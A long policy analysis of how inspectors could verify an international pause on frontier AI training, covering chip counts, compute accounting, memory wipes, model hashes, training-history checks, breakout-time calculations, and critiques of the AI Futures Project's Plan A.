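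The owner could hide training by declaring deliberately slow code for other jobs. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in a month, and the owner lists jobs that took 297,000, which apparently leaves only 3,000 unaccounted for. If reruns show that efficient code would have needed just 260,000, then 40,000 chip-days are unexplained, more than the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors therefore have to know how efficiently a job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

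Inspectors would also use accounting to verify that training has stayed below a threshold. They would need to know each run's starting weights as well as its length. Otherwise, an owner could split a forbidden run into several legal ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. If the record shows that one run started from another's weights, inspectors can add their lengths together.

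### Wiping memory

An owner who secretly trains on chips meant for inference has to store the altered model between training steps. Inspectors could require the owner to erase all memory at regular intervals and reload only the approved model. To confirm that nothing else remains in memory before the reload, they would send the machine a short starting number from which it calculates enough data to fill every location, then ask for the contents of random locations. The machine has about a thousandth of a second to answer, which is too little time to recalculate a missing value, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored the data.

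Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of this method. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. From measurements on a server with H200s, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. The firm had to correct its first results, which left out part of the security requirement. Including the disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours. A GB200 tray has about 15 terabytes of disk storage, and a disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160, taking over an hour and a half to write one terabyte.

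A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of an owner's computing time, which is tolerable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a wipe every few minutes, because even at 100 kilobytes a second an owner could load a small part of a new model in about eight hours. Amodo's method is far too slow for that. Keeping the disks outside the racks would save time, because inspectors would only have to clear the working memory. Some memory would still go unwiped, since the machine needs an operating system to carry out the wipe, and network switches have memory too. Amodo thinks a minimal system could leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, though that is enough for a small model.

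### Controls inside the chip

Chips could report where they are and what they have done, so that inspectors would not need to visit as often. To check a chip's location, servers around the world would send it messages and measure how long it takes to reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that whatever answered is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from another machine and fake the location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the method would require new chips, or an extra processor beside existing ones, with better protection against tampering.

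An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined state, because they were designed for finding faults and software can access them. More secure designs would build thousands of small security circuits into the chip, or enclose it together with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Nobody has a working prototype of secure on-chip metering. The paper cites one estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version of the enclosed design, which it says engineers could develop in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

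A more drastic idea is to change which chips factories make. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper from October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers, that proposes a pause of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which restrict certain operations that training requires. A large stock of these chips would be much less worrying than the same number of H100s. This would make future production easier to supervise, but the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that already exist would still need to be sealed, metered or destroyed.

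### Training hidden within permitted inference

The claim that a known site runs only inference is the hardest of these to verify, because much of modern training is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing power and looks just like serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that a party could produce the attempts at monitored sites and make the adjustments at hidden ones. The adjustments might need only about 5 per cent of the party's chips.

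The essay judges that ordinary bandwidth limits and current rerun prototypes would hardly slow this down. It sets three standards and argues that meeting any one of them would probably make such training impractical with today's methods:

- inspectors account for more than 95 per cent of the computing at known sites
- the owner wipes the memory every few minutes
- less than 0.01 per cent of the output escapes verification, compared with about 1 per cent in current prototypes

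When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these, but a later edit describes reruns and a form of accounting based on memory use as probably workable at short notice. Both judgements come from one person after about a week's study, so they are more useful as a list of targets than as a forecast. The essay also predicts that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such measures, but it makes no such prediction if AI systems are doing the research.

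The first standard is too weak for a strict training ban. If inspectors account for 95 per cent of the work of 10,000 H100s, the other 5 per cent comes to 15,000 chip-days a month. Two months of this is enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, without using chips at any other site.

Friedman raises a broader objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which criticises Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. He says Plan A would need declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. He argues that no such system is free of trust, because the parties still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. Optical splitters and independent testing could reduce the trust needed in the devices but not in the first declarations, and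 a party with no hidden chips would have nowhere to make the secret adjustments.

When inspectors cannot verify what a site is doing, the parties can switch it off. Inspectors then need only seals, meters and cameras, which work on today's chips and don't require knowing the country's total number of chips. Before reopening the site, the owner would have to offer a satisfactory way to check it, so inspectors would not have to prove that something was wrong. Shutting down known sites also weakens hidden ones. A party with 5 per cent of its chips hidden could no longer use the other 95 per cent to produce attempts for its secret training, so it would have to do all of that training with a twentieth of its former computing power.

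Under such a rule, if inspectors could reliably check only text services, data centres that generate video or run scientific models might have to close until someone developed a suitable test. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would let inspectors treat sites differently according to how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. That flexibility may be necessary to include military data centres in an agreement at all, but a government could also use it to keep open the sites that its rival most wants closed.

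## Whether an inventory of models can be verified

A party that has sealed a data centre still has the models it trained there. A *model inventory*, which lists those models, is much harder to verify than a list of chips. Somebody had to make and buy each chip, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy the file at almost no cost. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on an ordinary hard disk. Shavit expects such copying to be undetectable. Even if inspectors searched every declared data centre and found no unlisted model, a copy could still be on a disk elsewhere.

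Running a hidden model doesn't take many chips either. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for that trillion-weight model. Those chips could serve only a few users, but a weapons laboratory might not need more. Nobody can control the models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and accept that people will keep using the many with public weights.

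### Why a pause may need a list of models

Inspectors would need to know which models the chips may run even if an agreement limited known chips to inference, so the agreement would have to cover models, though leaving them out would be simpler. Otherwise a party could train a model in secret and serve it from a monitored site as if it were an old one. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the pause in that plan would probably work by letting known chips do only inference, so its inspectors would need this information too.

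The other reason is that further training of an old model can take far less compute than the original run. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP on models that predate the agreement, which is a tenth of their limit for training a new model. A run of that size would take 100 H100 chips about 29 days. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a fixed ban on post-training.

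With two different limits, whether a run is legal can depend on its starting weights. Suppose inspectors see a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP at a monitored site. They may approve it if it started from random weights, since it would produce a new, medium-sized model, but it is a violation if it started from last year's best model, even though the compute is the same. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, will not be enough to guard against covert development.

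### What a hash of the weights shows

The hash functions that could seal a list of chips can also show that a model existed by a given date. By the start date, each party would publish a hash of every model it wanted to keep using, which would reveal nothing about the weights. If the party later shows inspectors weights that produce one of those hashes, the model must have existed when the party published the hash. A party would gain nothing by adding hashes of junk files, because it couldn't later find working weights that matched them.

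A hash published on January 1 shows that the weights are no newer than that, but not whether the company finished them in December or two years earlier. The hash also covers only one exact file. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, and the rounded version has a different hash. Companies would have to register every version they use, or let inspectors repeat the rounding.

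Inspectors can check that particular answers came from a registered model by regenerating a sample of them. The results can match exactly if the inspectors know the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip was handling at once. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes evidence that would show which chip did each calculation and when. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods mentions a related use, confirming that the model a party submits for safety tests is the one it deploys, not a weaker substitute.

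Some chips can attest to which model they have loaded. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), this does not yet suit the largest models, and it requires trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer. The Chinese government, for example, is unlikely to accept Nvidia's assurances about American data centres.

If monitored chips may run only registered models, a party can't use an unregistered model on most of its hardware. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to register any model they sell. But a party could leave a model for a few military users unregistered and lose little.

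### Checking a training history

A hash doesn't show how a developer made the model or how much computing it took. For that, inspectors need a training history, which consists of the data, the code and settings, and a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the weights that the developer saved along the way. A lazy cheat could claim that the final weights were simply the random starting point and that no training took place. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure that would catch this and several subtler fakes:

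1. The developer hashes the training data and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of the data would change both.
2. The developer saves checkpoints during training.
3. Inspectors generate the starting weights and the order again from the data, and compare them with the declared history.
4. They test each checkpoint on a sample of the text the model had supposedly just read. Models briefly remember recent text unusually well, so a checkpoint that does no better on it than on unfamiliar text is suspicious.
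5. They retrain a few of the stretches between checkpoints to see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights.

Excluding the retraining, these checks used about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. They detected a training history that the researchers had spliced together from two different runs. When the researchers secretly added data to one stretch of training, the memory test did not detect it, but retraining that stretch did. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would still go undetected. The procedure also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist until the model produces them. This is a serious gap because so much post-training uses reinforcement learning.

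The main experiments used a model with 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the compute in a 10²⁴ FLOP run. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to a billion weights, which is encouraging. Still, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) seems optimistic in listing the origin of training data among what inspectors could verify now or soon. Choi and colleagues say that their tests are not provably robust.

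*SciCheck* (2026) argues that statistics alone cannot show that a training run took place, so some retraining is unavoidable. Its inspectors choose which stretches of the run to repeat using a random number generated only after the developer has committed to the checkpoints. As with a list of chips, 59 random checks would very probably expose a history in which 5 per cent of the stretches were false. For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, that means repeating only 0.6 per cent of the work. But a checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so storing 10,000 of them could require tens of petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing the stretches as training proceeds and deleting the other checkpoints.

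Cryptographic proofs might one day replace the retraining and keep the data secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports their overhead for inference, a lightweight form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven problems that researchers have to solve before such proofs are practical.

Inspectors can also compare the history with the computing recorded at the site. Training a model with 100 billion weights on two trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 35,000 H100-days. If 10,000 H100s spent a month on the job, according to the site's records, the history accounts for only about an eighth of the work. The developer may have run the chips very inefficiently, or it may have trained something else as well.

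### Three hard cases

Suppose a company finishes a model on December 31 and the pause begins the next day. If it publishes the model's hash before midnight, the model counts as old, even if nobody has had time to test it. If it forgets, a simple rule would be to treat the model as new, which is harsh but hard to abuse. Companies would rush to finish their runs before the deadline. An earlier cut-off date would stop the rush, but there might be no hashes from that date to check against.

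A stored checkpoint from an unfinished run is more troublesome, because it could let a hidden site that would otherwise be too small to matter finish the run. Suppose a company stops a planned run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 98 per cent. The whole run would take 1,000 hidden H100s about four years, but with the checkpoint they could finish the last 2 per cent in a month. Supervised deletion doesn't solve this, because it destroys only the copies that inspectors can see.

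Registering unfinished checkpoints would help if the company resumed the run at a monitored site. Shavit suggests that developers start every run from weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed, and a resumed checkpoint would fail that test. Drafters could also count the checkpoint as an existing model, so that the lower post-training limit applied. If the company finished the run at a hidden site, it could not pass the new weights off as an old model, because their hash would not be on the list, but it could still use them in secret.

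*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher), is harder still to police. The student has its own weights, so its hash is unrelated to the teacher's. Producing the answers is ordinary inference, and training the student can take little compute. Training a student with 30 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of answers takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in roughly a month. Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run that large, but they would not monitor a cluster that small.

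A student model is usually weaker than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads abilities rather than extending them. But a party could disguise the results of secret training by using a forbidden model to teach one that looked legal. For approved runs, the draft treaty would give inspectors all the training data, which they could check for exact matches with the recorded output of monitored models. Rewording the answers would defeat this check, and answers from a hidden teacher would not be in the records. The procedure by Choi and colleagues could confirm that the student was trained on a text, but not who or what wrote it.

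### Reconstructing runs from before the agreement

To find out whether a party left a model off its list, inspectors would have to reconstruct what its chips did before monitoring began. They could start with the company's logs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning, distinguishes between showing that nobody has altered a stored record and showing that the company did the computation honestly. A matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed. If a company hashes a 2025 log in 2027, it could have rewritten the log in 2026.

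Inspectors could check an old run by retraining stretches of it if the company kept the checkpoints, the data and its order. But the company would not have been bound by any rule about starting weights, so it would have had more freedom to construct a false history. Many of the chips already in use also lack the security features that Shavit's logging scheme needs. A company that wanted to hide a whole model would have little reason to invent a history for it, because it could remove the run from its logs or relabel it as inference.

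The amount of unexplained computing power limits how much training a party could have hidden. If reliable records explain 90 per cent of a year's work by 10,000 H100s, the remaining 10 per cent would be enough for a dozen training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for one of 10²⁶.

Energy bills can tighten that limit if the site used little power, but they can't show what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognising training from detailed power measurements, each set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary inference. Each rule wrongly flagged five kinds of non-training work at least 97 per cent of the time. One of these was inference with requests arriving in regular pulses. Two of the rules also missed about half the cases of a less synchronised form of training. A monthly bill contains far less information than these measurements.

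People who worked on a large run may remember when it took place, how many chips it used and what became of the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists search warrants and reviews of training code among its mechanisms, and these could help inspectors check such accounts. Former employees may be especially useful, since they can describe projects that no longer appear in the company's files. Customers may also have saved a public model's answers, and inspectors could check whether the registered weights give similar ones. All this evidence is more useful for confirming that a known model is genuine than for showing that no secret model exists.

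Companies could improve the record by publishing hashes of their training histories now. This would make the histories much harder to rewrite once a treaty gave companies a reason to do so, although Shavit points out that it would not prove they had trained no other models.

### Which claims inspectors could accept

| Claim by a party | How far inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| This model existed on the start date | Verifiable, if the party published a hash by then |
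| These answers came from this model | Verifiable at monitored sites, by rerunning samples |
| We trained this model as declared | Partly verifiable for new runs with commitments from the start, much less so for old runs or reinforcement learning |
| We have trained no new model and no old one further | Bounded by hidden chips and unexplained chip-hours |
| We had no other models on the start date | Loosely bounded by past computing power, otherwise a matter of trust |
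| We have deleted every copy of this checkpoint | A matter of trust |

The bounds on training become less reassuring over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a pause, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years in would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. This is one reason their draft would restrict research as well as training.

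A cautious government would assume that its rival has kept every model and checkpoint it ever made. It could still agree to a pause if it were confident that the rival had too little unmonitored computing power to train any of them much further.

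## The order of the stages and how much hidden compute they can tolerate

How much a rival's unmonitored chips matter depends on what they could produce and how soon anyone would notice. A party that kept 17 H100s in one room would break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows 16, but it would need more than four and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with them, and no government would end an agreement over that. Negotiators therefore need to decide what counts as a *significant violation*, one large enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. A violation is technically significant if a party trains a model that the agreement should have prevented, and militarily significant if the party gains an advantage that its rival can't offset in time.

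Nuclear inspectors can judge a violation against the amount of plutonium needed for one bomb, but AI has no equivalent amount. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they set their limits low. The usual substitute is a training run above the agreed threshold, mainly because inspectors can measure it.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a party would need to get from the start of its cheating to a significant violation. For hidden chips, it follows from the figure of 29,000 H100-days for 10²⁴ FLOP. If F is the threshold and H is the number of hidden H100-equivalents, then

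breakout time in days = 29,000 × (F / 10²⁴) / H.

Suppose a party has hidden 200,000 H100-equivalents, which can do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours and reach about 6 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, but would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁷. A hidden stock of this size is therefore far too large under a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but may be tolerable under one of 10²⁷.

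These times may be overestimates. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would do around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which is about three times the rate per chip assumed above. At that rate, the 200,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month and a half. A government worried about cheating should probably plan for the faster rate, since a cheat could train with 8-bit numbers or run its chips more efficiently.

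The formula also gives the largest remainder a government can tolerate. If the government would need T days to detect a hidden project and stop it, that limit is 29,000 × (F / 10²⁴) / T. The results below use the slower rate.

| Time to detect and respond | Threshold 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 | 2,900,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
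| 1 year | 80 | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Physical searches become unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, every figure in the table is below that limit, so a government could search competently, find nothing and still have no assurance. With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, every figure is well above the limit.

The formula treats all the hidden chips as one machine, so its estimate is pessimistic. Chips spread across a hundred sites with slow connections would take longer, and some might contribute nothing. The relevant quantity is the largest group of chips that could work on one run undetected, which may be much smaller than the hidden total.

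### Starting before anyone accepts the count

The case for beginning without a trusted inventory has four premises:

1. After the start date, no new chips reach undeclared sites.
2. The hidden remainder on that date is no larger than some known maximum.
3. That many chips could not complete a significant violation before the other side detected them.
4. The other side would then respond in time to deny the cheat any benefit.

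If all four premises are true, both sides can start now without knowing how many chips the other has hidden, and improve the count later. But some of the premises are weaker than others.

The first is the easiest to satisfy, because so few factories can make the chips. It is safest if chip production halts completely. If factories kept producing about 10 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the output of 2025, a leak of 1 per cent would add 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents each year. Inspectors would also have to track new chips until they were installed in racks, since an audit that stopped at the sale would miss the kind of diversion alleged in the Supermicro case.

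For the second premise, a maximum exists, but it is uncomfortably high. If China declared 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the central total in the rough chip balance for the end of 2025, a cautious American government would have to allow for another 1.1 million undeclared, mostly because of smuggling. Working together, the undeclared chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under four weeks.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is part of a more encouraging exercise. One analyst counted the chips China could have obtained, while another estimated how many it would need to train and serve its models. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million before comparing results. Both estimates had large uncertainties, so the agreement may be partly luck. Their figure is a million above the central figure in the chip balance, though the two may not cover the same date or the same chips. A government's choice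 of estimate could therefore matter more than anything its inspectors find in the first year.

The third premise depends almost entirely on the threshold. If a hidden project with 200,000 chips had a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month, it would face a 40 per cent chance of discovery before it finished a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A project with 10,000 chips would be harder to find, but it would need about eight years for the same run, so even a 1 per cent monthly chance would add up to about 60 per cent. The same 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and the chance of discovery in that time would be close to zero at either monthly rate.

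The fourth premise is the weakest, because it concerns what governments would choose to do. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. This is fast by diplomatic standards, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. But in five days, 200,000 chips could complete 35 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, they could complete only about 3 per cent of a run that size.

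If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. The treaty's executive council, led by the United States and China, can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort and obliges the other parties not to retaliate. But the accused state may sit on the council, and a promise not to retaliate offers little protection when the target is a nuclear power.

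A milder response is for the honest side to resume its own training. If it still has 2,000,000 chips in working order, it can repeat in nine days the work that 200,000 hidden chips did in 90. A moderate hidden remainder is therefore much less dangerous, but this protection weakens as the cuts deepen. After a 90 per cent cut, the honest side would have 200,000 chips and would need the full 90 days.

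So the four premises support an early start when the threshold is high, but not at 10²⁴ FLOP, at least as far as hidden chips are concerned. One answer is to lower the threshold as the chip count improves. If up to a million hidden chips might be working together, a government can have 90 days' warning only of runs above about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Once inspectors can rule out more than 100,000, that figure falls to 3 × 10²⁶, and at 10,000 to 3 × 10²⁵.

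The drawback is that the first, high threshold would leave a lot of dangerous training legal. The parties could avoid this by banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the first day at known sites, where inspectors can check, and admitting that they can't yet enforce the ban elsewhere. Since the known sites probably contain most of the world's chips, an incomplete ban would still stop most large runs.

### Counting first

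The most orderly sequence is to agree on the inventory and only then start to cut. Neither side gives anything up until it knows what the other has, and a percentage cut has a proper baseline. The staged plan in an appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues is close to this approach:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments start tracking chips and make limited declarations.
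2. They exchange confidential lists each year of their most consequential AI systems and of data-centre locations and capacities. They also warn each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods for verifying chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with its limits on training runs and on unmonitored clusters.
5. Governments use the time to prepare for AI systems more capable than people.
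6. They build such systems, if they have solved the problems.

Under the full agreement, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into a smaller number of monitored buildings.

No binding limit applies before the fourth stage, and factories can keep adding chips during the first three. The world's AI computing power roughly doubled in 2025. If it doubled twice more during the talks, from 20 million H100-equivalents to 80 million, a count with an error of 5 per cent could be wrong by 4 million instead of 1 million. Even if inspectors reduced the percentage error every year, the number of chips they missed could still grow.

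Scher and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the same paper, where they warn that delay spreads hardware more widely and gives states time to build secret facilities. They describe the six stages as hypothetical and do not recommend them. The order mostly reflects how earlier arms control developed. Its advantage is political, because the two governments could agree to nearly everything in the first two stages through their existing dialogue.

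Some of the counting can also begin without an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing power, and that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A government that did this would enter the talks with its own estimate of the other side's computing power and a set of sites it could use to check the other side's list.

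### Stopping first

The parties could instead halt production of new chips and the largest training runs at once, then have inspectors count the existing stock, which would no longer be growing. Inspectors could begin with visits, chip counts and cameras. The parties would need to finish most of the count within a few years, because unrecorded breakdowns make the total less certain as the chips age.

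The main difficulty with a halt is that it freezes the balance of computing power between the parties. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins and China has 8 per cent, according to a footnote in Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. China would have to accept that ratio for as long as the halt lasted. It might prefer this to falling further behind, but it would surely ask for something in return, such as a larger share of later production.

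A halt is also expensive, and each side would have to begin it while still doubting the other. The parties could reduce the risk by giving the halt an expiry date. They might stop training for a year and extend the halt only if inspectors had lowered their upper estimate of the remaining hidden compute to an agreed figure. If a state obstructed the count, the halt would lapse, but that threat would deter only a state that wanted the halt to continue.

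### Cutting in small steps

In the third sequence, both sides make small equal cuts while the count improves, and the size of each cut depends on how good the count has become. Suppose a government is willing to face a hidden stock up to a quarter the size of its own remaining stock. It can then cut down to four times the maximum number of chips its rival might be hiding. With 2,000,000 chips at the start, it could go this far:

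| Most chips the rival could be hiding | Smallest stock the government would accept | Total cut so far |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1,600,000 | 20% |
| 200,000 | 800,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 90% |

The quarter is an invented figure, and a more nervous government would choose a smaller one. The rule is attractive because neither side ever has to trust a total, and a party that wants deeper cuts has a reason to help the other side's inspectors. But a party content with the present level can stop the process by not cooperating.

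Small cuts also do very little to slow training. After the first one, the government still has 1,600,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 18 days. This sequence is too slow to pause AI development on its own, but it could work well after a halt. The parties would first stop adding new chips and close or monitor the known sites, because neither step requires knowing the total number of chips, and then destroy chips at whatever rate the count allowed.

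### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, has three stages, which are described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not listed as an author. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing chips, and finally move them all into data centres that both sides can audit. Inspectors from both countries would monitor chip factories, which would sell only to licensed customers. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to prepare.

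This order seems right because it satisfies the first premise before anyone tries to satisfy the second. But under Plan A, chip production continues and the number of monitored chips keeps growing. The plan restrains AI mainly by limiting research into better algorithms.

Alexander reports that the two governments could expect to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the version of the scenario with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029,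 when the world has about 200 million.

Half a million hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, but Plan A can still consider a decade safe because its forecasters define breakout as the point when a hidden project could overtake everyone else. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used openly for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has. The hidden project can read whatever the others publish but can't use their chips.

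The decade therefore depends on the rest of the world continuing to train AI. If all other training stopped, or if cuts had reduced the known stock to a few million chips, the same 500,000 chips would make a formidable project, perhaps the only one making progress. Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips because they want a much stricter stop. The two plans tolerate very different amounts of hidden compute because they are meant to prevent different things, so Plan A's reassuring figure can't be used to defend a deep cut.

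The estimate of 98.5 per cent also looks optimistic. Epoch AI's median figure for smuggling into China alone is about 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Some of that would be found, since the plan assumes that two governments would search thoroughly, with access to the sellers' records, and many buyers of smuggled chips would have no reason to resist an amnesty. But the range comes from a model, not from a real search. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

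### Better algorithms shrink the tolerable remainder

A fixed threshold offers less protection each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an agreement would have to cut its threshold to a third each year to keep the same protection, and the number of hidden chips it could tolerate would fall too. The next table starts from 320,000 chips, the number it could tolerate with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and 90 days to detect and respond.

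| Years after the start | Largest tolerable hidden remainder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 107,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 |

After a little more than three years, the tolerable remainder would be too small for physical searches to find. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar jump would cut a tolerable remainder of 320,000 to about 45,000 with little warning. Breakdowns of hidden chips would help only slightly. If 10 per cent failed each year, the danger from the same hidden stock would still grow by a factor of 2.7 a year.

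They would restrict the research itself, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. The AI Futures Project accepts less secrecy and more risk. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their research, so a hidden project would get it too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's release post, one critic argues that this leaves out the most effective way to slow progress, a ban on researchers sharing their discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replies that such a ban would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant suggests that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress works only at large scale, in which case hidden projects would benefit much less from it. That share is very uncertain, and the risk of publishing the research depends heavily on it.

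In the same discussion, a contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue more slowly. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also be easier to inspect, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can at least count.

### Restricted chips can return to training

A party could also commit a violation with its declared chips, and an accurate count doesn't reduce that risk. If a party with 2,000,000 declared chips threw out the inspectors, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks. Unlike with hidden chips, the other side would know at once, but it would have very little time to act.

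Davidson's objection in Forethought concerns this danger. He compares the growing stock of chips under Plan A to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's forecasters estimate that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, would run about five times as fast with every tenfold increase. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

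To prevent this, the AI Futures Project relies on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them an encrypted signal. If either side broke the deal, it would lose its chips, and the other side very probably would too.

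Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Detection might take days, by which time the cheat could have copied its new model elsewhere. The honest side would then have to sacrifice its own data centres, and eventually much of its economy, without recovering its lost lead. He finds the comparison with nuclear deterrence discouraging, because fear of retaliation would deter the honest side from punishing the cheat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. It also says the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. The AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals.

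The draft by Scher and colleagues has such a procedure, but it also leaves the chips in place. They acknowledge that if everyone dismantled both chips and factories, a country might take a decade or more to recover, which would give the others far more time to intervene. They keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and trust that good verification and political will would make up for the shorter warning. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that such a clause might achieve little.

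Davidson leans towards halting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. The main argument is that a hardware halt is easier to reverse. Governments can start building chips again later, but they will be very reluctant to destroy chips once they have built a hundred times as many. He admits that software improvements are more likely to leak to hidden projects, and he is not sure which approach is safer. His argument about order is still convincing. A halt to new chips should come early, because each month of delay makes the chips harder to count and any later breakdown of the agreement worse.

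### How much assurance is enough

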